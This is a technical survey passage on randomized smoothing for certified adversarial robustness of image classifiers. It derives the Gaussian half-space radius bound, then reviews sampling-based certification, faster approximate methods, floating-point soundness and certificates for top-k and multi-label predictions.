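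How much an attack changes A's probability depends strongly on the shape of the region where the classifier returns A. Consider three classifiers, with σ and the length of the perturbation δ both still 0.5. Each uses only the noisy input's position along the direction of δ, and each returns A for 90% of noisy copies of the clean input. If the other label lies beyond a single boundary on the side away from the attack, the attack raises A's probability to 0.989. If the other label occupies both ends symmetrically, A's probability falls to 0.736. If the other label lies beyond a single boundary in the direction of the attack, A's probability falls to 0.611. By the lemma, no classifier with the same clean probability can have a lower attacked probability than 0.611, however irregular its decision region.

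### From half-spaces to a radius

The half-space for the predicted label has to contain exactly the known clean probability. Cohen and colleagues place its wall so that

S_A = { z : δ·(z − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖₂ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) }.

For the clean input, δ·(X − x) is a normal random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖δ‖₂, which can be written σ‖δ‖₂·Z with Z standard normal. The probability of S_A is therefore Pr( Z ≤ Φ⁻¹(p_A) ) = p_A, as required. The attack adds ‖δ‖₂² to the same quantity, so that δ·(Y − x) = σ‖δ‖₂·Z + ‖δ‖₂². Y lands in S_A when

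Z ≤ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ,

and the lemma gives

p_A* ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ).

The matching calculation for a half-space of clean probability p_B on the far side gives, for every rival label j,

p_j* ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ ).

One calculation is enough for all the rivals, because none has a clean probability above p_B and the right-hand side increases with that probability.

The smoothed classifier still returns A if the lower bound for A is greater than the upper bound for the rivals. Since Φ is an increasing function, this happens when Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ. Solving for the length of δ gives the certified radius

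R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ),

and the prediction is certain for every perturbation shorter than R. The formula stays valid if a safe lower limit replaces p_A and a safe upper limit replaces p_B, which matters because in practice both have to be estimated from samples. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius follows from these two probabilities alone.

In the worked case, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.2816 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.2816. A perturbation of length 0.5 equals the noise level, so p_A* is at least Φ(0.2816) ≈ 0.611 and p_B* is at most Φ(−0.2816) ≈ 0.389. The prediction therefore doesn't change, because p_A* is still larger than p_B*. The certified radius is 0.25 × 2.563 ≈ 0.64, the perturbation length at which both bounds equal one half.

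The worst-case decision boundary is 0.64 units from x, and 10% of the noise centred on x falls beyond it. An attack of length 0.5 straight towards the boundary moves the centre of the noise to within 0.14 units of it, so more than half of the noise is still on the original side. An attack of length 0.64 puts the centre on the boundary, and the vote is tied.

In the same example, the older bounds are looser than the half-space bound. At a distance of about 0.20, where PixelDP can no longer separate the labels, the half-space bound still guarantees a probability of at least 0.81 for A and at most 0.19 for B. At the limit of the Rényi bound, the half-space bound still guarantees at least about 0.60 for A and at most about 0.40 for B. The table gives the radii at σ = 0.5 for three pairs of clean probabilities.

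| p_A | p_B | Differential privacy | Rényi divergence | Half-space bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 1.16 |

PixelDP gains little from near-certain predictions because the rule for the Gaussian mechanism requires β to be at most 1. Even with p_A = 1 and p_B = 0, its radius is only 0.57σ, or about 0.29 in this example. The half-space radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1 and p_B approaches 0. Cohen and colleagues find this unlimited growth reasonable because Gaussian noise can reach any point of the input space, so f can return A with probability 1 only if it returns A almost everywhere.

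The linear form of the privacy inequality also weakens its bound. For fixed β and γ, the lower limit (p_A − γ)/e^β is a straight line in p_A, whereas the half-space bound is a curve. A privacy guarantee holds for all classifiers, including the worst-case half-space, so its line can never rise above the curve. The line can come close to the curve at one value of p_A, but the gap must grow on either side.

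A prediction can be certified even when A gets fewer than half of the votes. If p_A = 0.4 and no other label has more than 0.2, the formula gives a radius of about 0.15 at σ = 0.5. With only two labels, p_B is 1 − p_A, and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The short form can be checked on a classifier whose robustness is already known. If f divides the input space with a single flat boundary at distance q from x, then p_A = Φ(q/σ), and the certified radius is σ · (q/σ) = q, which is the exact distance to the boundary. A larger σ multiplies the radius in the formula, but it also spreads more noise across the boundary and lowers p_A, and for a flat boundary the two effects cancel. For a deep network they need not cancel, and the best σ has to be found by experiment.

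### One calculation for the whole ball

The derivation removes the two obstacles to an L2 certificate at different steps.

A single comparison can cover all the infinitely many perturbations in a ball of radius R because the bounds depend on δ only through its length. Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, so rotating δ rotates the worst-case half-space without changing its probability. The bounds also get steadily worse as δ gets longer, so if they separate the labels at length R, they separate them at every shorter length.

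The lemma removes the need for a formula for the adversarial label probabilities by replacing the network's decision region with a half-space, whose probability is a single value of Φ. The only difficult integral left is the clean probability p_A. Because it belongs to one known input, x, a defender can estimate it by running f on noisy copies of x, and needs no such estimate at any attacked point.

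The worst-case half-space depends on the direction of δ, and no single classifier can be the worst in all directions unless the clean probabilities are trivial. The real network may therefore be more robust than its certificate. The proof still holds because it needs a valid bound for each δ separately.

The derivation also explains why the dimension d does not appear in the formula. Only the noise component along δ can mask the perturbation. In all directions perpendicular to δ, X and Y are distributed identically, so those directions don't help distinguish them. On a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.5, the full noise vector is much longer than a perturbation of length 0.5, but only because the noise is spread over 3,072 dimensions. Its component along δ has standard deviation 0.5, the same as the perturbation's length.

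These simplifications depend on the noise being Gaussian. Li and colleagues point out that the half-space argument needs isotropic noise and is therefore hard to extend to other norms. Their approach also covers perturbations limited in ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. With Laplace noise of scale λ, it gives an ℓ1 radius of −λ · log(1 − p_A + p_B), which is tight when there are two labels.

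*UniCR* (Hong, Wang and Hong, 2022) extended the likelihood-ratio argument to any noise with a continuous density. Unlike in the Gaussian case, the regions of low ratio are generally not half-spaces, and their probabilities have no simple formula. For each direction of δ, UniCR therefore estimates the distribution of the ratio by sampling, then searches for the length at which the two bounds meet. An outer search looks for the direction in which this length is shortest. Certification takes less than ten seconds per image, and for Gaussian noise the results closely match the formula of Cohen and colleagues, while PixelDP's radii are far smaller. Unlike that formula, however, UniCR depends on a search over directions, and the radius it reports is too large if the search misses the most dangerous one.

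### A smoothed probability cannot change quickly

Applying Φ⁻¹ to both bounds puts them in a simpler form. For every label i and every perturbation δ,

| Φ⁻¹(p_i*) − Φ⁻¹(p_i) | ≤ ‖δ‖₂/σ.

In other words, Φ⁻¹ of the label probability, as a function of the input, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) and *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) came out within a few weeks of each other, and both prove this version for the noisy average of any function with values between 0 and 1, not only for label probabilities.

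The radius follows from the rule that a margin of m is safe up to distance m/L, where L is the most the margin can change per unit of distance. Here the margin is Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B). An attack can lower the first term and raise the second, each by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so L is 2/σ and the safe distance is σ/2 times the margin. The Lipschitz bounds of 2018 used the same rule, but their L was a product over the layers and was usually far too large. With smoothing, L depends only on the chosen σ, so at σ = 0.5 it is 4 for a base classifier of any depth.

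The proof by Salman and colleagues looks at the slope of p_A instead of at a finite perturbation. Let h(z) be 1 where f returns A and 0 elsewhere, let Z be a vector of independent standard normal numbers, and let u be a direction of length 1. The slope of p_A in that direction is

(1/σ) · E[ h(x + σZ) · (Z·u) ].

With p_A held fixed, this average is largest when h is 1 exactly where Z·u is highest. That region is again a half-space, and the slope is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p_A is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)). Multiplying the two slopes gives 1/σ.

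By the slope formula at σ = 0.5, a label probability of 0.5 can change at a rate of up to 0.80 per unit of distance, but a probability of 0.99 can change at only 0.05. The Φ⁻¹ bound uses this difference, which a single limit on the slope of p_A ignores. Salman and colleagues also prove such a limit, √(2/π)/σ, which certifies a radius of only 0.25 in the worked case. Their constant can be halved, because h is never negative and only the half of the noise with Z·u above zero can increase the slope. The radius then rises to 0.50, still less than the 0.64 certified with Φ⁻¹. Even if p_A were 1, the halved constant would certify no more than 0.63, whereas the Φ⁻¹ version would have no upper limit.

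Levine and colleagues needed the general version because their outputs are not labels. They study saliency maps, which give each pixel a score for its importance to a prediction, and they want the most important pixels to stay the same under attack. Suppose two pixels have smoothed scores a and b. The Lipschitz bound guarantees that a's pixel still ranks at least as high as b's after any perturbation of length ρ or less, provided that

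Φ( Φ⁻¹(a) − 2ρ/σ ) ≥ b.

With σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, a score of 0.7 is sure to stay above any score up to about 0.55. These two scores add up to more than 1, which the probabilities of two competing labels cannot do, but the bound still holds because its proof treats each output separately. Classifiers that return several labels at once can produce such scores, since an image can contain both a dog and a cat.

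*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) applies the same lemma to feature encoders, networks that output a list of features instead of a label. The paper defines a robustness score between 0 and 1 for the smoothed encoder, and Φ⁻¹ of that score again changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. If the score is 0.9 on the clean input and σ is 0.5, the score is at least 0.611 after any perturbation of length 0.5.

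## Estimating the clean label probabilities by sampling, 2019 to 2026

To use the half-space bound, a defender has to estimate the clean label probability p_A by running the base classifier f on noisy copies of the input and counting the labels. With n independent copies, the standard error of this estimate is at most 0.5/√n, however many pixels the image has. For 100,000 copies, that maximum is 0.0016.

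A sample proportion can exceed the true probability, and overestimating p_A makes the certified radius too large. Cohen and colleagues therefore use a lower confidence limit instead of the proportion. Their procedure, CERTIFY, became the standard way to turn the theorem into certificates.

### The certification procedure

CERTIFY takes an input x, a noise level σ and a permitted failure probability α, which Cohen and colleagues set to 0.001. It has four steps:

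1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most frequent label, A, as a guess.
2. Run f on n = 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the number k that receive label A.
3. Compute from k a lower limit p_low for p_A.
4. If p_low is above ½, return the label A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_low). Otherwise abstain.

The third step uses a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The lower limit p_low is the value of p at which k or more votes out of n would have a probability of exactly α:

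Σ over j from k to n of C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n−j) = α.

If the true p_A were below p_low, the probability of a count at least this high would be less than α. The interval is one-sided because only an overestimate of p_A could make the certificate invalid. It needs no normal approximation because the number of votes for a fixed label is exactly binomial.

Suppose that σ is 0.5 and 90,000 of the 100,000 copies receive label A. Then p_low is about 0.897, and the radius is 0.632, compared with 0.641 if p_A were known to be exactly 0.9. With 900 votes out of 1,000, p_low would be about 0.867 and the radius about 0.56. In this case, the first thousand samples give most of the radius, and the other 99,000 recover most of the remaining difference.

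The second step needs fresh samples because the label that wins the first vote may have won partly by chance, and counting the same votes again would bias the estimate of its probability upward. A wrong guess in the first step does not weaken the guarantee. If A is not the label that g returns, its probability is at most ½, so p_low can exceed ½ only if the confidence limit fails, and the procedure usually abstains.

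CERTIFY uses 1 − p_low as the upper limit for the runner-up's probability, p_B, instead of estimating it. This assumes the worst case, in which all the remaining probability belongs to one rival. The shortcut is simple but sometimes gives a smaller radius than the full formula. If p_A = 0.7 and no rival has more than 0.1, the full formula gives a radius of 0.45 at σ = 0.5, while the shortcut gives 0.26. With the shortcut, a label that wins with 40% of the votes gets no certificate. Classifiers that return several labels need simultaneous intervals to limit several probabilities at once.

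### Where chance enters

The radius that CERTIFY returns is random, because another run would draw different noise and get a slightly different count. The smoothed classifier g and the probability p_A are fixed. A run can go wrong only if p_low exceeds p_A, which happens with probability at most 0.001. Otherwise, the theorem guarantees that no perturbation shorter than the returned radius changes g's prediction.

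The 0.1% chance of error therefore applies once per run, however many perturbations an attacker tries against g. Even if p_low is too high, the certificate may still be correct, because the real network is usually more robust than the worst-case half-space classifier.

The failure probability adds up over images. Over 10,000 test images, an α of 0.001 allows ten failed limits on average. A defender who wants all 10,000 certificates to hold together with 99.9% confidence can set α to 10⁻⁷ for each, which reduces the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify only from 3.81σ to 3.60σ. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that their certified accuracy on ImageNet was not very sensitive to α. Running CERTIFY repeatedly on one image and keeping the largest radius raises the failure probability above α, because it selects for the runs in which the limit failed.

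### The ceiling on the radius

The theorem allows an unlimited radius as p_A approaches 1, but a finite sample cannot show that p_A is 1. Take the most favourable case, a base classifier that returns A everywhere. All n samples agree, so the equation for the lower limit reduces to p^n = α, and

p_low = α^(1/n).

For α = 0.001 and n = 100,000 this is 0.001^(1/100000) ≈ 0.99993. The radius therefore stops near 3.81σ, although the true one is infinite. Larger samples raise the ceiling very slowly:

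| Samples, all in agreement | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

A radius of 4σ needs about 218,000 agreeing samples (Cohen and colleagues give the rough figure of 10⁵), and 5σ needs about 24 million. The ceiling also explains why published curves of certified accuracy against radius fall gradually and then drop suddenly to zero, at the radius where even a unanimous vote is no longer enough. A defender can raise the ceiling by raising σ, since the two are proportional.

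### Predictions, and how an attacker can prevent them

The certificate applies to g, which nobody can evaluate exactly, so a deployed system answers queries with a second sampling procedure, PREDICT. It runs f on n noisy copies of the input and compares the counts of the two most frequent labels. If a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven with probability at most α, PREDICT returns the leading label. Otherwise it abstains. For example, if α = 0.001 and f assigns 100 copies to only two labels, the leading label needs at least 67 votes. The probability that PREDICT returns a label other than g(x) is at most α.

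PREDICT takes much less computation than certification. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per image with 100 noisy copies of each image, and 65% of the predictions were correct. PREDICT abstained on 12% of the images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

Those figures are for clean images, and an attacker can make abstention far more common without leaving the certified ball. For the worst-case half-space with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.64. A perturbation of length 0.6 towards the boundary lowers the probability of A to 0.53. The label from g is still A, as certified, but A gets only about 53 votes from 100 copies. PREDICT needs 67 to return a label, so it abstains more than 99% of the time. It would need roughly 2,600 copies to return a label in half of its attempts.

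Cohen and colleagues describe this weakness and suggest fixing it by certifying a smaller radius within which A keeps a definite lead. If the defender requires p_A* to be at least 0.75 in this example, the half-space bound gives a radius of 0.30 instead of 0.64. Within that smaller radius, the system needs only 100 copies to return A about 97% of the time. Published certificates normally use the larger radius, so they guarantee that an attacker cannot change g's label, but not that the deployed system will give an answer.

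### Cutting the number of samples

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image with a 110-layer network on a single consumer graphics card, and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with a 50-layer network. They certified only 500 ImageNet images. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that the full set of 50,000 would have taken over 1,500 hours on the same card. Certification is still slow on newer hardware, partly because the networks have changed too. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard procedure took 9.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image on a data-centre card, using a transformer for ImageNet.

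Some methods save samples while keeping the guarantee for each input. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, start from the observation that more samples cannot raise p_A itself. They can only bring p_low closer to it. A better base classifier can raise p_A, and Horváth and colleagues build one by averaging the scores of k networks that differ only in the random seed of their training. Noise pushes each network's margin up or down, and part of that movement cancels in the average. If the correlation between networks is ζ, averaging multiplies the variance of the margin by

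(1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k,

which approaches ζ as k grows. When the average margin favours the right label, a smaller variance leaves fewer noisy copies on the wrong side. In one CIFAR-10 example, they calculate that going from one network to 50 would raise the expected certified radius by 191%, while drawing 50 times as many noisy copies for a single network would raise it by 28%. The advantage is largest for inputs near a decision boundary. When p_A is already close to 1, the number of samples is the tighter limit.

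An ensemble multiplies the computation needed for every sample, so Horváth and colleagues combine it with staged sampling. The defender fixes a target radius r in advance and draws copies in stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000. After each stage, the procedure stops if the lower limit is high enough to certify r, or if an upper limit shows that further sampling is very unlikely to help. The lower limit could be wrong at any of the four stages, so each stage uses α/4 (a Bonferroni correction) to keep the total failure probability at or below α for each input. The last stage has 120,000 copies instead of 100,000 to make up for the stricter limit.

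The saving in samples depends on the radius. For r = σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, an ensemble of ten needed 55 times fewer samples than the standard procedure, and a single network 34 times fewer. At r = 0.75, or 3σ, the single network needed only about five times fewer. Certifying 3σ takes more than 6,000 agreeing samples at the stricter limit, so the first two stages can reject an input but can't certify it. The ensemble also saves computation by skipping its remaining networks when the first few agree on a label, and returning the average of those few. This changes the base classifier slightly, but the theorem holds for any base classifier.

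Staged sampling tests whether an input is robust at r but does not find the largest such radius. If a defender looking for that radius samples until the estimate looks good, an ordinary Clopper–Pearson limit is not valid, because sampling is more likely to stop after a run of results that are favorable by chance. Voráček (2024) used confidence sequences, which are limits that hold at every sample size simultaneously, so sampling can stop at any time. In tests by Lin and colleagues, this cut certification time from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet, with almost the same certified accuracy.

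### Replacing the samples with a prediction

Three methods from 2026 avoid most of the noisy runs at certification time. They are much faster, but none keeps the guarantee that CERTIFY gives for each input.

Laplace-bridged smoothing replaces the network with an approximation that is easy to sample. Lin and colleagues run the network once on the clean input and compute the slopes of its last hidden layer with respect to the input. Treating the network as linear around x makes the label scores approximately Gaussian under noise. The Laplace bridge formula then converts this Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. The program draws 100,000 such lists, counts how often label A has the highest probability, and applies the Clopper–Pearson limit and the usual radius formula. Drawing a list of ten numbers takes very little computation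 compared with running a deep network. Certification took 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, the time for one CIFAR-10 image fell from 691 seconds to 1.4.

Lin and colleagues write that the method preserves the formal guarantee, but their argument is incomplete because the confidence limit covers only the error from drawing finitely many lists, not the difference between the approximation and the network. They prove a bound on the error of the Gaussian-to-Dirichlet step, but they do not compute one of its constants, and the certificate does not subtract the bound. The bound also leaves out the error of treating the network as linear, which is small only when the noise is small, and smoothing uses large noise.

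Their own results suggest the difference is very large. On CIFAR-10, with networks trained without noise, the standard procedure certified no images at radius 1.0, while the reported certified accuracy for Laplace-bridged smoothing was 75.2%. A radius of 1.0 at σ = 0.5 requires p_A to be at least 0.977. If the smoothed network met that threshold on three quarters of the images, 100,000 direct samples would have easily confirmed it. The reported radii seem to describe the linear approximation, and they give no guarantee for the smoothed classifier g, either for single inputs or on average.

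RRISE moves the sampling to a preparation phase. Park and colleagues run the base classifier on 10,000 noisy copies of every training image and record each label's share of the votes. They then train a second network, the surrogate, to predict those shares from the clean image. At certification time, one run of the surrogate gives a label and an estimate q of its probability.

The surrogate's estimate q can be higher than the true p_A, so Park and colleagues subtract a safety offset c, set by conformal calibration. They sample the true vote on held-out images and measure how far q exceeds a Clopper–Pearson lower limit. They choose c to cover this excess for a chosen share of the images. A new image then satisfies p_A ≥ q − c with at least a chosen probability if it is exchangeable with the calibration images, which roughly means that it comes from the same source. If q − c is above ½, the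 certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(q − c).

This probability is an average over images, so RRISE may err on every image of some difficult kind if such images are rare enough. CERTIFY errs with probability at most 0.001 on any given image, however unusual. An attack also breaks the assumption of exchangeability, because an attacker can choose a perturbation that makes the surrogate overestimate. The surrogate is an ordinary network with no protection against this.

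Park and colleagues report that RRISE comes within 0.84 percentage points of the standard procedure's certified accuracy at radius zero, with one run per image instead of 10,000. On CIFAR-10, the runs saved make up for the preparation after about 50,000 queries. But the accuracy comparison allows an error on 25% of images, and stricter levels need much larger offsets. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs with 100 labels, the offset c is 0.16 at the 25% level, 0.44 at 10% and 0.57 at 5%. Since q cannot exceed 1, an offset above 0.5 leaves no image with a positive radius. Yet the paper lists a certified accuracy of 33.91% at every level, which contradicts its own definition and suggests that the figure ignores the offset. If so, the 0.84-point gap is evidence that the surrogate predicts labels well, but not that its certificates are nearly as strong as the standard procedure's.

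Zargarbashi and colleagues introduced proxy certificates, which allow for attacked inputs. The proxy adds noise to the received image once, runs the network, and approves the prediction if the score is above a threshold λ. To set λ, they run the full sampling certificate on a few hundred unlabelled clean images. The proxy can falsely approve a prediction only where the full method fails to certify it, so they choose the lowest λ at which the proxy rarely approves such images.

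The half-space bound extends this from clean images to attacked ones. Because the proxy looks at a noisy copy, its chance of approving an image is itself a smoothed probability, and a perturbation of length r can raise it only so far. To keep false approvals at or below 5% under attack, the rate on clean images has to be at most

Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ ).

At σ = 0.5 this is 2.7% for r = 0.14, 0.4% for r = 0.5 and 0.08% for r = 0.75. The calibration rule counts one extra error as a precaution, so r = 0.75 would need over 1,200 calibration images even if the proxy never made a mistake. Zargarbashi and colleagues used between 200 and 500, and they report results for this version of the method only up to r = 0.5.

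On ImageNet at r = 0.14, the proxy needs one run and the sampling certificate needs 1,950. Both also need 50 runs on noisy copies to choose the label by vote, so the proxy reduces the total from 2,000 runs to 51, a factor of 39. The proxy approved 56% of the images, compared with 70% for the full certificate. The difference grows with the radius, and at r = 0.5 the shares were 29% and 55%.

The defender can also run the full certificate on any image the proxy does not approve. This approves 72.35% of the images, compared with 70.06% for the full certificate alone, but saves only a factor of 2.4. The extra 2.29 points are images that the proxy approved and the full certificate would have rejected.

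The 5% limit is again an average over clean images, calibration sets and noise, so the error rate for a rare class may be higher. It assumes that the attacker can perturb each image but cannot choose which clean images arrive. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method for uses such as monitoring or auditing large collections, where a limited share of wrong approvals may be tolerable.

### Real numbers and computer numbers

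Even CERTIFY is sound only if the computer meets the theorem's assumptions of real-number arithmetic and exact Gaussian noise. Programs instead use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the spacing between neighbouring numbers depends on their size. As a result, adding noise to an input can leave traces of the original value in the last digits.

In the common 32-bit format, a pixel of 0 plus noise of about 0.1 gives a multiple of 2⁻²⁷. A pixel of 1 plus noise of about −0.9 also gives about 0.1, but the sum is a multiple of 2⁻²⁴, because numbers near 0.9 are spaced more coarsely. Only one in eight multiples of 2⁻²⁷ is also a multiple of 2⁻²⁴, so a base classifier could inspect the last digits of many pixels and work out with near certainty which image the noise was added to. This would be impossible with exact Gaussian noise, since the two distributions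 overlap and the multiples of 2⁻²⁴ have probability zero under both. The half-space bound depends on that overlap, which can almost vanish on a computer.

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, showed that this flaw can produce false certificates by building classifiers for which the standard procedure certifies a radius that contains an adversarial example. They designed these classifiers to exploit the flaw, and there is no obvious reason why an ordinary trained network would depend on the last digits of its input. But the theorem is attractive mainly because it assumes nothing about the network, and a defender who has to assume that the network ignores rounding errors loses part of that advantage.

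Voráček and Hein's repair uses discrete noise that a program can draw exactly from fair coin flips. The theorem still applies if the base classifier f first rounds its noisy input to a fixed grid, because the rounding is part of f. Pixel values of digital images can already lie on such a grid, and then rounding x + ε gives the same result as adding the rounded noise to x. The program can therefore draw the rounded noise directly, with probabilities that are differences between values of Φ, and add it in whole-number arithmetic, which makes no rounding errors. Voráček and Hein found that this runs at essentially the same speed as the usual procedure and gives matching certificates for the standard classifiers they tested.

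## 2019 to 2022: guarantees for several labels at once

A radius from CERTIFY guarantees one label, but many systems return several. Search engines and recommender systems show a list of results, and commercial image-recognition services return the few most likely labels. For these systems, whether the correct label stays on the list matters more than whether an attack changes the first label. Some photographs also have several correct labels, so a user may want to know how many of them an attack can remove.

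### Keeping a label in the top k

A top-k prediction is the set of the k labels with the largest label probabilities. *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019) gives the length a perturbation must reach before a given label l can drop out of that set. The noise is the same as before, and the base classifier f still gives each noisy copy exactly one label. When k = 1, this length is the radius that Cohen and colleagues had found.

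To push l out of the top k, an attacker has to raise k rival labels to at least the level of l. Applying the half-space bound to each rival separately and comparing l with the k-th strongest gives a valid but loose guarantee. The worst case for a single rival is that all the noisy copies farthest along the direction of the attack get its label. This can't happen for several rivals at once, because each noisy copy gets only one label.

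Jia and colleagues therefore bound rivals in groups. If v rivals count as one label, its clean probability is the sum of theirs, and the half-space bound limits how large the sum can become under attack. The weakest member of the group cannot exceed the group's average, so dividing the limit by v gives an upper bound for that member. Let b₁ ≥ b₂ ≥ … be the clean probabilities of the rivals, and let B_v = b_(k−v+1) + … + b_k be the sum of the v smallest among the k largest. The certified radius for l is the value of R that solves

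Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_l) − R/σ ) = min over v from 1 to k of (1/v) · Φ( Φ⁻¹(B_v) + R/σ ).

The left side falls and the right side rises as R grows, so the equation has only one solution. For groups of two or more, the solution generally has no formula. A program solves the equation for each v by binary search and keeps the largest radius.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and k = 3, and l has a probability of 0.4 while three rivals have 0.2 each. Bounding the rivals one at a time gives a radius of 0.15, which is no better than the top-1 radius even though the attacker now has to promote three rivals instead of one. Bounding them as a group, with a combined probability of 0.6, gives a radius of 0.21. All four labels tie at 0.25, and a perturbation shorter than 0.21 cannot lower l from 0.4 to 0.25.

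A defender who knows only p_l can use a shorter argument. A label with more than 1/(k + 1) of the votes cannot have k rivals at or above its own level, because the votes would add up to more than 1. So l stays in the top k under every perturbation shorter than

σ · ( Φ⁻¹(p_l) − Φ⁻¹(1/(k + 1)) ).

Compared with the top-1 formula σΦ⁻¹(p_l), this adds 0.67σ for k = 3 and 0.97σ for k = 5.

Jia and colleagues also proved that their radius is tight if the assumed probability bounds are consistent with one another. For every longer perturbation, they construct a base classifier that has the given clean probabilities but drops l from its top k. The hard part is dividing the noise outside l's half-space so that every rival gains enough. In the example, the 20% of the clean noise farthest along the attack has a probability of 0.34 after a perturbation of length 0.21, while the 20% nearest the boundary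 has only 0.18. If a band holding 20% of the clean noise slides from one end to the other, its attacked probability passes through exactly 0.25. One rival gets that band, and the other two can divide the rest in the same way.

Jia and colleagues tested the networks published by Cohen and colleagues, using σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies per image. They measured certified top-k accuracy, the share of test images whose correct label provably stays in the top k. On ImageNet at radius 0.5, this was 46.6% for k = 1, 57.8% for k = 3 and 62.8% for k = 5. On CIFAR-10, it was 45.2% for k = 1, 58.8% for k = 2 and 67.2% for k = 3. About 16% of the ImageNet images have no certificate for first place but have one for the top five. That certificate covers only the correct label, so an attack may still move it from first to fifth place and replace the other four labels.

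Grouping rivals also works without Gaussian noise. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) applied this grouping to attacks that change a few pixels by any amount. Its smoothed classifier takes a vote over copies of the image that keep a random selection of pixels and blank out the rest. With five changed pixels, the certified top-3 accuracy on ImageNet was 69.2%. An L2 certificate converted to the same task gave only 9.0%, because changing five colour pixels can produce a perturbation with an L2 norm of √15 (about 3.9).

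### Photographs with several correct labels

A multi-label classifier returns a set of labels, such as "dog", "bicycle" and "person" for one photograph. MultiGuard, which Jia and colleagues published in 2022, certifies such classifiers against L2 perturbations. For each noisy copy, f returns its k′ highest-scoring labels, and g returns the k labels that appear most often in those sets. The label probabilities therefore add up to k′ instead of 1. k′ and k can differ, and in one of the main experiments f returned one label and g returned three.

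Let T be the set of true labels of an image and t their number. The certified intersection size e is a number for which MultiGuard can prove that

| T ∩ g(x + δ) | ≥ e for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ R,

where the bars stand for the number of labels in the set. The proof guarantees how many true labels remain, but not which ones. If e = 1 for a photograph of a dog and a bicycle, one perturbation may remove "dog" and another may remove "bicycle", but none can remove both.

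The theorem holds for any set T, so it doesn't require the true labels, which a deployed system lacks. The system can instead set T to the labels that g returns for the received image and certify how many of them g would still return under attack. If it chooses T from the same votes that it uses for the certificate, it needs both an upper and a lower limit for every label.

The top-k theorem already gives a certificate of this kind. A defender can compute a radius for each true label and count the labels whose radius exceeds R. But this method treats the true labels as competitors of one another. It also allows for a different perturbation against each label, although the attacker must use a single perturbation against all of them.

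### What a successful attack would require

Jia and colleagues prove MultiGuard's theorem by contraposition. They derive a condition that must hold if an attack succeeds, so no attack can succeed when the condition is false.

Suppose g returns fewer than e true labels after an attack. Then at least t − e + 1 true labels are missing, and at least k − e + 1 of the k returned labels are false. Since g returns the labels with the largest probabilities, each of these false labels has an adversarial label probability at least as large as that of every missing true label.

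The defender cannot know which labels would change places, so the proof has to cover every combination. The hardest combination to rule out has the t − e + 1 weakest true labels missing from the predicted set and the k − e + 1 strongest false labels in it. The proof certifies e if a lower bound for the strongest of those true labels exceeds an upper bound for the weakest of those false labels.

With two true labels and k = 3, an attacker who wants to remove both has to lift three false labels above them. Removing only one requires lifting two false labels above it.

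### Labels that share the votes

The half-space bound still applies to each label separately, because f's set either contains a label or does not. For groups, Jia and colleagues extend the Neyman–Pearson lemma to several functions at once. Let F_i(z) be 1 if f's set for the point z contains label i, and 0 otherwise. For any group of labels, the sum of these functions is at most k′ at every point. Let S be a half-space of points with δ·(z − x) ≤ c, and let X and Y again be the noisy inputs before and after the attack. The extended lemma states that if

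(1/k′) · Σ Pr( F_i(X) = 1 ) ≥ Pr( X ∈ S ),

where the sum runs over the group, then

(1/k′) · Σ Pr( F_i(Y) = 1 ) ≥ Pr( Y ∈ S ).

A mirror-image statement, with the half-space on the far side and both inequalities reversed, gives upper bounds.

Jia and colleagues prove this by repeating the single-label proof with the average (1/k′)ΣF_i in place of one function. The proof still works because the average always lies between 0 and 1. The result also follows from the ordinary lemma, which covers classifiers that make random choices. A classifier that runs f and then returns one of f's k′ labels uniformly at random will return a label from the group with probability (1/k′)Σp_i. The half-space bound applies to this probability, and multiplying by k′ gives a bound for f.

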